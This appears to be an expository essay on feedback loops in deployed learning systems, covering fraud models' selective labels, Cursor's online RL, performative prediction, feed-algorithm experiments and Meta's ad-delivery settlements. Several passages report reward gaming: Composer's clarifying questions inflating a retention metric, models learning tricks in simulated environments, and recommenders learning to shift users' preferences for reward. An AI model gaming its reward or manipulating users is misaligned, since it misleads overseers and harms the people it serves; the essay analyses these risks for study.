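Designers also use unscored actions on purpose. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and wrong suggestions are distracting. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.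 If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, so users would have rejected nearly all the suggestions the model stopped showing. An operator can check this only by counting attempts as well as successes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists both the acceptance rate and the rate at which completions appear among the measures for its own coding assistant.

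### Payments that nobody sees completed

When a fraud detection system blocks a payment, the payment never goes through, so nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Researchers call this missing feedback the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model trains on. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits the machine-learning version to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. It also notes that medical statisticians had described a closely related problem by 1983, in which only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. Courts and welfare agencies have the same difficulty. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if it releases the defendant on bail.

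A model trained on data with missing feedback doesn't predict quite what its operator wants to know. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem for data produced by human decisions. The model predicts outcomes for the people an earlier decision-maker selected, while the operator wants predictions for everyone.

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, had this problem when it retrained its fraud model. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat described a model that blocked every payment with a fraud score above 50. A year later, the company trained a new model with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and it performed much worse. Manapat did not think changes in fraudsters' methods explained so large a drop. The new model had been trained on data from a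 year when the old one was already blocking payments.

Blocking payments can remove most of the fraud from the next model's training data. In an example with invented figures, Manapat describes a model that scores a million payments and blocks the 100,000 that score above 50, of which about 80,000 are fraudulent. The other 900,000 include 10,000 frauds that the model missed. If a successor is trained only on approved payments, those 10,000 are the only frauds in its data, and fraud appears to make up 1.1% of payments when the true figure is 9%. If the old model blocked every payment from a certain anonymising service, the new data contain no such payments, so the successor has no basis for blocking them and may let them through.

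### Releasing some blocked payments at random

Manapat's basic remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked, and wait for the outcome. In the example, that means 5,000 payments, of which 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 stands for 20 similar payments, so it gets a weight of 20 in training. The company can also use the weights to measure how well the model is doing. The 4,000 frauds represent 80,000, and the model missed another 10,000, so it identifies 89% of all fraud. To learn this, the company has to let through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped.

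If the company releases a flat 5% of the payments it would otherwise block, much of the cost comes from payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises, for example 30% at a score of 55, 20% at 65 and perhaps one in 10,000 at 100. The company then weights each released payment by one divided by its release probability, so a payment released at 20% counts five times. It can also use these records to work out how a different threshold would have performed, without having to adopt it.

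A single payment with a weight of 10,000 can swing the results, and Stripe's measurements jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day window. The method also assumes that cases are independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe has to release or block a customer's whole session.

*SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a fraud system, built on a language-model agent, that learns without deliberately releasing payments it would otherwise block. The agent scores payments from 1 to 5, and the system blocks 4s and 5s by default. It uses the outcomes of 3s that went through to decide which 4s it could safely allow. This causes no extra fraud, but it relies on 4s near the blocking threshold resembling 3s, and it provides little information about the 5s.

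### Alerts and feedback in card fraud

Many card systems approve a suspicious payment and alert an investigator, who phones the cardholder and labels the payment as genuine or fraudulent. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) studied this arrangement with 21.8 million European card transactions from 2013–14 and 7.6 million from later in 2014. About 0.2% were fraudulent. In the experiments, a classifier ranked each day's transactions by risk, investigators checked the top 100, and the classifier retrained on the results. The 2013 data averaged 160,000 transactions a day, so investigators checked fewer than one in a thousand, and the classifier's ranking determined which ones.

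Labels for the other transactions came a week later. By then some cardholders had reported frauds, and the system counted everything else as genuine. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed therefore entered the training data labelled as genuine.

The table gives the share of the 100 daily alerts that were really frauds, for classifiers that used the labels in different ways.

| Training labels | 2013–14 data | 2014 data |
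|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both, in separate classifiers with averaged predictions | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Pooling the investigators' labels with the delayed labels did worse than using the investigators' labels alone, because the delayed labels vastly outnumbered them. Keeping the two sets separate gave the best results on both datasets.

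These percentages cover only what the classifier flagged. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a later and larger study by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues of more than 75 million transactions, also measured how well each classifier ranked all transactions. The classifier trained only on investigators' labels was by far the worst at this, although it had done well on the top alerts. It had learned to tell frauds from false alarms among suspicious payments, but its training data included few ordinary ones.

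In the larger study, the researchers also tried to correct the imbalance by weighting each investigated case according to its chance of selection, but the results got worse. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be investigated, so they received the lowest weights, and the classifier learned least from the cases most likely to be frauds. Weighting did correct the bias when the researchers instead drew training cases at random from payments above €500. Stripe also bases its weights on a random draw, with odds that it sets. Under a strict top-100 rule, the payment ranked 101st has no chance of being checked, and weighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that nobody has examined.

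Investigators' own rules can leave similar gaps. In the system the study describes, some rules block payments, for instance those on unsecured websites, before the classifier scores them, so the classifier gets no examples of what these rules block. If the investigators later withdraw such a rule because it causes too many false alarms, the classifier has learned nothing that could replace it.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask investigators to spend some of their time on less suspicious cases, since investigators would ignore such requests and every extra check would leave a high-risk payment unexamined. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, argue that insurers should still investigate some less suspicious claims. They simulated an insurer that predicts fraud from two characteristics of a claim, each with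 a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigates the likeliest fraud keeps choosing claims with the highest values of both characteristics. From these claims it can learn only the sum of the two weights, so 1.5 and 0.5 fit the results as well as 1 and 1. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the insurer would put the chance of fraud at 82% for a claim that has only the first characteristic and 62% for one that has only the second, when both should be 73%.

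In 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, the estimates settled on wrong values under this strategy, but on the right ones when the insurer chose claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. The simulation used a simple model, and Revelas and colleagues leave a proof to later work. A test on real claims would need a sample investigated at random, which the usual strategy doesn't produce.

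### Moderators' reversals as training data

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields with selective labels, though the evidence there is much thinner than for card fraud. A network that trains on its moderators' reversals uses them as labels, and if moderators review only the removals that somebody appeals, those labels depend on who appeals.

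Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages, and 200 removals in each are mistakes. Half of the authors whose posts were wrongly removed appeal in the first language, but only a tenth do in the second, because the appeal form is badly translated. Moderators restore 100 posts in the first language and 20 in the second. If training counts all other removals as correct, the classifier's error rate appears to be 10% in the first language and 2% in the second, when it is 20% in both. Updates will then make the classifier more lenient mainly in the first language, where more authors appeal.

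Counting each restored post twice in the first language and ten times in the second would give the correct total of 200 for both. To find those weights, the network has to check a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. This is cheaper than releasing payments, because a moderator can read a removed post without putting it back online.

Treating past decisions as the truth can also make a model look better than it is. *Argo-Bench* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for thieves among a simulated company's couriers. As its instructions suggested, the model used an older risk engine's decisions and staff-confirmed theft cases as labels. Against these labels, its best classifier scored 0.932, so it ranked a labelled thief above a labelled honest courier 93% of the time. *Argo-Bench* calls this history "reliable in one direction only", so the score largely measures agreement with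 the old engine. GPT-6 Astra's report described the labels as proxies.

### Labels from outside the loop

Another remedy is to find labels that arrive whether or not the model flagged the case. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes training one model on investigators' findings and a second on later escalations. Chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and gets the money back, can similarly reveal fraud that the model rated as safe. But they come slowly, so Stripe waited about 60 days for disputes before using a month's payments. They also exist only for payments that went through and that a cardholder noticed.

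Differences between reviewers can supply some of the missing feedback. If a strict reviewer and a lenient one receive similar cases, the lenient reviewer's approvals show what would have happened in some of the cases the strict one refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out how much an analyst can learn from such differences. When all reviewers refuse the same kind of case, this comparison isn't possible. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the experts' shared judgement as the label for those cases. This gives the model something to learn from, but it also preserves any mistake that all the experts make.

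### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula may contain a flaw, but they argue that these flaws are also easier to notice. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes behave differently in simulated environments and learn tricks there.

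Composer's history only partly supports the argument. Monitoring exposed the clarifying questions, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints from users. Programmers have little reason to object to a question that sounds reasonable. The share of edits that stay in the code could even rise as the questions become more common, because a model that edits only when success is likely will make fewer bad edits. The gains in the A/B test may well be real, but an overseer can't confirm that from the share of edits that stay without also knowing how often Composer attempted one.

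The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but users can react only to what they notice. An edit with a security hole may run perfectly, stay in the code and earn a full reward. Users typically respond to Composer's edits within an hour. If someone finds the hole after 30 days, Cursor could have released as many as 144 more versions by then. The company now sells tools for finding such faults. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, 2026) introduced one bot that looks for security problems and another that watches for failures after new code goes live.

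Users sometimes notice a harm but don't mind it. A viewer who enjoys borderline posts has no reason to report them, and a user who talks an assistant out of a refusal is pleased with the answer. The people harmed are outside the conversation and leave no feedback, so live training rewards the harm, and each additional satisfied user strengthens the signal. To correct this, the operator needs a score from someone other than the user. Cursor, for example, could send a random sample of accepted edits to a security reviewer and subtract from the reward for each fault, weighting the deductions to account for the small sample.

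## When a system changes the people and data it is judged on

Another weakness of user feedback as a check on a deployed learner is that the system influences the users. A news site that recommends angry articles may drive away readers who dislike them and make the remaining readers want more of them. The site's predictions of who will click then become more accurate, partly because the readers have changed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes.

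Ordinary drift would happen even without the system. If engineers train a crash predictor on summer data, its winter data will include snowy roads whatever it predicts. A collision alarm, by contrast, changes its own data whenever it prompts a driver to brake in time, as its designers intend. Krueger and colleagues therefore object only to shifts that improve a system's score in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, where later training on preferences the model has changed can deepen the shift.

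### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

The news site could also predict clicks more accurately if its least predictable readers left. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present when the behaviour would improve performance. Training reveals the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

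On the news site, the incentive is present whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. Training that scores each recommendation only on the click that follows can hide this incentive, because a reader's departure affects only later scores. Even if a different training method revealed it, the learner might not act on it, for instance because it can't work out which articles drive people away. An overseer who doesn't see a small model driving readers away therefore can't assume that a larger model trained in the same way wouldn't do so.

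### Two tests for short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues built two tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed. In the first, a supervised learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best predictions are 0 and 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is zero in the next round. With squared error as the loss, a prediction just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current loss but removes the first number's variance from the next round's loss. If both variances are 1, doing this every round lowers the average loss from 2 to 1.25. A learner that minimises only its present error should keep predicting 0 for both.

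The second task is a prisoner's dilemma in which a reinforcement learner plays against its own previous move.

| Reward | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so only the current round's reward counts and the learner should defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test because it gives up reward now to improve the situation later, as a recommender would by accepting fewer clicks today to make its readers more predictable.

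Ordinary training methods passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. The loss and the reward stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often failed, and more frequent replacement made failure more common.

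Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection among them rewarded the delayed benefit of cooperating. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round scored one point more than a learner that made the same current move after defecting. Learners that cooperated in the current round had usually cooperated before, so selection tended to keep them.

Even without a population, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. The learner could not observe its own previous move, so it averaged the rewards for each action over situations that its earlier actions had created. A spell of defecting lowered the average reward for defecting until cooperating looked just as good. This happened only with specially chosen starting conditions, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Still, it is a reason for caution about the claim that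 a system which scores each decision separately can't plan ahead. Such a system can settle into behaviour that brings later rewards if its data leave out how its own actions changed the situation.

A change of training method can thus start a behaviour even though the stated objective stays the same, and an overseer who reviews only the objective would miss the change. Companies can create similar selection without population-based training. Suppose a company runs five versions of a recommender for a month, each on a different group of users, and keeps the version with the highest engagement. A version that made its users easier to please has an advantage, even if it was trained only on immediate clicks.

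### The simulated news site and context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network picks the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. Seeing a type of article at the top always increases that type of reader's interest in it. Readers return more often if the top article interests them. The network trains only to predict clicks.

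Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, which selected networks for accuracy every ten steps. Each trial used 20 networks. Selection made the networks more accurate, and readers' interests drifted sooner, faster and further. The readership typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps, and did so faster with selection. Compared with ordinary networks of the same accuracy, the selected networks caused less shift below 60% accuracy and more above it, so a test on weak models would have been falsely reassuring. The researchers built the readers' responses into the simulation, so it can show how much selection adds to a shift but not how strongly real readers respond.

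A proposed remedy called context swapping rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner to occupy that copy gets the benefit. In the two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

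On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without such training it mainly hampered learning. All copies of the site started with the same readers, but the readers then changed in different ways, so the best recommendations in one copy were no longer the best in another. Real groups of users differ from the start, so it is doubtful that an operator could rely on context swapping.

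### Retraining on outcomes that a model has influenced

A model can change the data it is judged on even when no incentive is involved. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens under repeated retraining, when each new model is fit to outcomes that the previous one helped to produce.

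D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears when a model with parameters θ is in use. This distribution is ε-sensitive if any change in the parameters moves it by at most ε times the size of that change. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth. A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

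Retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here γ is a lower bound on how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten retrainings leave less than a thousandth of the original distance.

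When any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, every outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Jumps like this are common in practice, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Stripe, for example, blocked payments with a score above 50.

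A system that has settled may still perform poorly. The model at a stable point is the best fit to the data it produces, but a different model might do better on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the stable model and the best one are close together when the data respond weakly to the model. When the response is stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to a single stable point, and the model there has the highest loss of all the available models.

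### How feedback changes the size of a correction

A model with a single output shows how feedback affects an intervention. Suppose outcomes average m + eθ when the system's output is θ, and each retraining sets the system's prediction to the average outcome. Predictions are partly self-fulfilling if e is positive and partly self-defeating if e is negative. Without intervention, the output settles at m/(1 − e).

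An overseer now subtracts c from every output. The output falls by c on the first day, which lowers the average outcome by ec, and the next retraining builds that change into the prediction. The total reduction becomes c + ec + e²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − e) for any e between −1 and 1. (With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is the size of e, so this is the same range in which the theorem guarantees convergence.)

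Suppose a bank's average estimate of default risk has settled at 10%, with m = 5 and e = 0.5. A regulator thinks the estimates are too high and orders the bank to lower each one by 2 percentage points. Interest rates fall, fewer borrowers default, and the retrained model predicts less risk. The final estimate is 6%.

A navigation app has likewise settled on a predicted delay of 10 minutes for a bypass. Here m = 15, and e is negative (−0.5) because drivers avoid roads with long predicted delays. To draw traffic out of the centre, the city has the app subtract 2 minutes from its prediction. More drivers choose the bypass, the real delay grows, and the retrained model predicts a longer one. After the subtraction, the app's prediction settles at 8.67 minutes.

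| Reduction in the output | Bank (e = 0.5) | Navigation app (e = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 2 | 2 |
| After one retraining | 3 | 1 |
| After two | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| After three | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| In the long run | 4 | 1.33 |

The bank's updates double the correction, while the app's updates offset a third of it. At e = 1, the reduction would grow by 2 with every retraining, and at e = −1 it would alternate between 2 and 0.

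The result also depends on where in the software the subtraction happens. In both examples, the model learns to predict the outcome and the overseer adjusts the prediction afterwards. If engineers instead train the model so that its output after the subtraction matches the outcomes, the model learns to add the 2 back. The bank's reduction then shrinks from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and eventually to nothing, although the subtraction remains in the code.

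Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data no matter when the operator deploys it. If this were true of people, withdrawing a feed algorithm would eventually undo its effects.

### Switching X's feed on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, compared the effects of switching a feed algorithm on and off in an experiment. The researchers recruited active US users of X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The table compares those who had to switch with those who stayed on the same feed.

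| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X, in standard deviations | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The effects of switching on are all statistically significant, unlike those of switching off. Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

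Gauthier and colleagues trace much of the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. In these users' chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than for people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so these posts would still arrive even if an operator froze or deleted the ranking model. This differs from routing around because the effect persists without further updates.

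The experiment never switched the feed algorithm on and then off for the same person. The evidence for persistence comes from comparing two groups that had initially chosen different feeds and may differ in ways the researchers could not observe. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits. A small sample is also unlikely to explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, because the group switched off was three times the size of the group switched on.

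Earlier experiments had only switched algorithms off. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports similar results from another platform, where users without personalisation spent 35% less time but held political attitudes no different from those of other users. They also shared fewer toxic posts, though the drop was partly offset because they shared such posts at a higher rate. Finding no effect on attitudes after switching an algorithm off is equally consistent with the algorithm never having influenced anyone and with its influence lasting after it is removed. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers also need to switch the algorithm on for people who have been using the platform without it.

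Users who try to correct their own feeds have mixed success. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts that watched videos on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then rejected that topic for 200 videos by either skipping its videos or marking them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how much of the topic appeared, and "Not Interested" usually worked better. When accounts went back to watching, the topic often dominated the feed again, more so for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but they define it by comparison with accounts that kept rejecting the topic, which can't distinguish a system that kept a record of the old interest from one that lost it and learned it again.

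### A sleep reminder that increased night-time use

Interventions also produce data that a recommender can learn from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and it stopped for each user once one of these reminders had appeared. In a sample of 200,000 users, half from the boosted group, about 18% of the boosted users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

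The boosted group's night-time use rose by 14.75% that week and its total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six more weeks. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed more interest in celebrity content than the recommender had estimated, and that the recommender changed its recommendations accordingly. In the eight weeks after the boost ended, the boosted group's feeds contained more from categories popular with fans of celebrity content. The share of games, for example, rose by 3.9% relative to its usual level, while the share of books fell by 2.4%. If the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content, people should also have become especially likely to watch these categories when the feed offered them. Instead, they became more likely to watch nearly all categories,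 with no clear link to celebrity content. Their use of live streams, which a separate system recommends, did not change.

Some of the evidence fits less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. The researchers also expected the recommender to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Those users had the largest increases in recommended celebrity videos, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully exclude a general increase in people's attachment to the platform. The experiment had no comparison groups with a frozen recommender, which could have tested for this.

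The campaign shows why an overseer should keep measuring after an intervention ends, but it doesn't count as routing around, because it never reduced night-time use. The measured effect may understate the true effect, since both groups shared parts of one recommender.

### Whether recommenders gain by changing people

None of these experiments establishes that a recommender changed people because doing so improved its score. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that training for long-term engagement creates a direct incentive to change people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Simulations support the argument. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a Q-learning recommender learned to raise its reward by polarising its simulated users, whom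 the designers had made susceptible to polarisation.

The opposing view is that changing people brings small, slow gains compared with guessing what they already like. Extreme posts may attract clicks at once, so training would favour them even if nobody's views changed. The data from X fit this explanation too. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system that promoted whatever was popular could have shifted opinions as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, described the evidence for the first three concepts as mixed, with definitions that vary from paper to paper.

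A platform could test this by training two recommenders that differ only in their time horizon, one on immediate clicks and the other on a month's engagement. It would run them on separate groups of users for some months, then show both groups the same random selection of items and compare what the users chose. If the long-horizon system's users had changed more, and in ways that made them easier to please, that would be evidence that the system was acting on the incentive to change them.

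Shortening a system's planning horizon may remove its incentive to change people, but it doesn't stop changes that occur as a by-product. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. They propose estimating such shifts before release and penalising those that depart from a "safe" baseline, such as how preferences would develop under random recommendations. By their measure, the reinforcement learning recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

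The penalty would also discourage changes people welcome, as when a recommender introduces a listener to jazz. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a system can separate welcome changes from manipulation only by learning which preferences people want to have. Asking them after the change is not enough, because people whose views have been altered by a feed may approve of the result. An operator could ask new users before the feed has had time to influence them, and store their answers where later updates can't change them.

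## When a constraint is met and the harm remains

Finding out what people want is slow, so overseers often use rules that are easier to check. They may forbid a system from using a piece of information, or require a measured result to stay within bounds. A system can obey either rule while much of the harm continues, because its updates keep increasing the training signal in any way the rule allows.

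### How a deleted input comes back

Suppose a platform shows an ad for rented flats to half of its 1,000 users, choosing those with the highest predicted chance of clicking. The users fall into two equal groups, A and B. In group A, 6% of users click on such ads, compared with 2% in group B. The platform also records whether each user follows a home-improvement page. In group A, 80% follow it, compared with 20% in group B. Within each group, followers and non-followers are equally likely to click.

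While the model has each user's group as an input, the page adds nothing to its predictions, and the ad goes only to group A. The operator then deletes the group labels from the data. Until the next retraining, the model gives everyone the same score, so the ad goes to an even mix of the groups.

The model then retrains on clicks from that mix. The 500 followers include 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, and on average 26 of them (5.2%) click. Among the 500 non-followers, an average of 14 (2.8%) click. The retrained model therefore ranks followers first, and 80% of the people who see the ad are again from group A.

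More inputs like this make the reconstruction more accurate. The table assumes that each input splits the groups 80 to 20, as the page does, and that inputs are unrelated to each other within a group.

| Inputs left in the data | Share of the ad's audience from group A |
|---|---|
| The group itself | 100% |
| No correlated input | 50% |
| One | 80% |
| Three | 90% |
| Five | 94% |
| Nine | 98% |

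Real inputs overlap, so each would add less than it does here, but a large platform records far more than nine facts about a user. The system routes around the deletion in the strict sense. The deletion lowers group A's share by 50 points on the first day, but after retraining with nine correlated inputs, the share is only 2 points below where it started. Nothing in the training refers to the groups, and the updates only fit the model to whatever predicts clicks.

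The operator could delete the page too, but then the next best stand-in would take its place. The operator could instead keep the group in the training data and give every user the same blank value for it when serving the ad. The page then gets no weight, because the group already accounts for the clicks, and the audience stays even. For housing ads in the United States, this could be legally risky. When the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2022, it argued that designing algorithms to rely on users' race or sex was itself discrimination. But if the operator deletes the group everywhere, it can no longer measure whether the audience is skewed.

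### The 2019 settlement and Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's housing ads have been subject to both kinds of rule. The advertiser's targeting choices determine who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's delivery system then chooses which of those people see it. Early critics focused on targeting, because advertisers could include or exclude people by traits closely tied to race or sex.

In March 2019 the company settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights group. From that December, housing advertisers could no longer use targeting options that described or related to legally protected groups. The company also modified Lookalike Audience, a tool that finds users who resemble the people on a list, such as an advertiser's customers. It called the modified version Special Ad Audience.

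Sapiezynski and colleagues audited both versions in a 2022 paper, *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They found that demographic bias persisted despite the settlement, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). The flat-rental example suggests why this could happen. If most of an advertiser's customers are men, a search for people with similar interests will find mostly men, even without gender as an input. But proxies such as interests may not be the whole explanation, because the Justice Department later alleged that the tool's algorithm could still consider race, religion and sex.

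The 2019 terms also mostly did not address how ads were delivered. Imana and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ads with neutral targeting still reached audiences skewed by sex and race. When it introduced its next remedy, Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect who sees an ad even without targeting by gender, age or postcode.

### The 2022 settlement and its measure of variance

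The Justice Department filed its lawsuit and a settlement on 21 June 2022, and a federal court approved the settlement six days later. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. It also paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta's largest commitment was to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which had to keep a measured result within limits rather than restrict inputs as the 2019 terms had.

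"Variance" has a special meaning here, different from the statistical one. An impression is one showing of an ad. For each ad, Meta compares the share of impressions that went to each group with a baseline called the eligible ratio:

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the baseline is 50% men and 50% women, and an ad gets 700 impressions from men and 300 from women. Its variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.7| + |0.5 − 0.3|) = 0.2, or 20%. Matching the baseline would require moving 200 of the 1,000 impressions from men to women.

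Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race. It takes sex from users' profiles. It keeps no record of race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcode areas, then adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.

### How the system adjusts bids

Each time a user could see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads competing for that user. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's score as

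total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a learned prediction of whether the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. It can introduce a skew even if advertisers bid the same amount for everyone. Suppose the bid is 2, the quality score is 0.01, and the estimated action rate is 3% for a typical man and 2% for a typical woman. The ad scores 0.07 for the man and 0.05 for the woman. If a rival ad scores 0.06 for both, the first ad wins the auction for the man but not for the woman.

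The VRS multiplies the bid. A multiplier of 1.5 raises the woman's score to 0.07, so the ad is shown to her. A multiplier of 0.8 lowers the man's score to 0.058, so it isn't shown to him. Either change makes the audience more balanced, but the second does so without showing the ad to any more women.

A machine-learning module decides whether to adjust up or down. It receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the platform knows about the user, but it does not receive the user's sex or race. The VRS therefore reduces a skew by using the same kind of correlated information that lets a model rebuild a deleted attribute.

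This design also has an advantage over deleting an input, because the VRS keeps measuring the audience throughout a campaign. If the action-rate model comes to favor men more, the measured variance rises and the VRS can make a larger correction. The model's updates therefore can't easily restore the skew in impressions, though they can still affect anything the variance formula leaves out.

### Targets and reported compliance

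Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets, rising in stages, for the share of housing ads that must stay within 10% or 5% variance. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked Meta's results every four months. The table combines figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023, 2024).

| Ads within the limit | Target, Jan–Apr 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug 2024 | Result |
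|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% variance | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% variance | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% variance | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% variance | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

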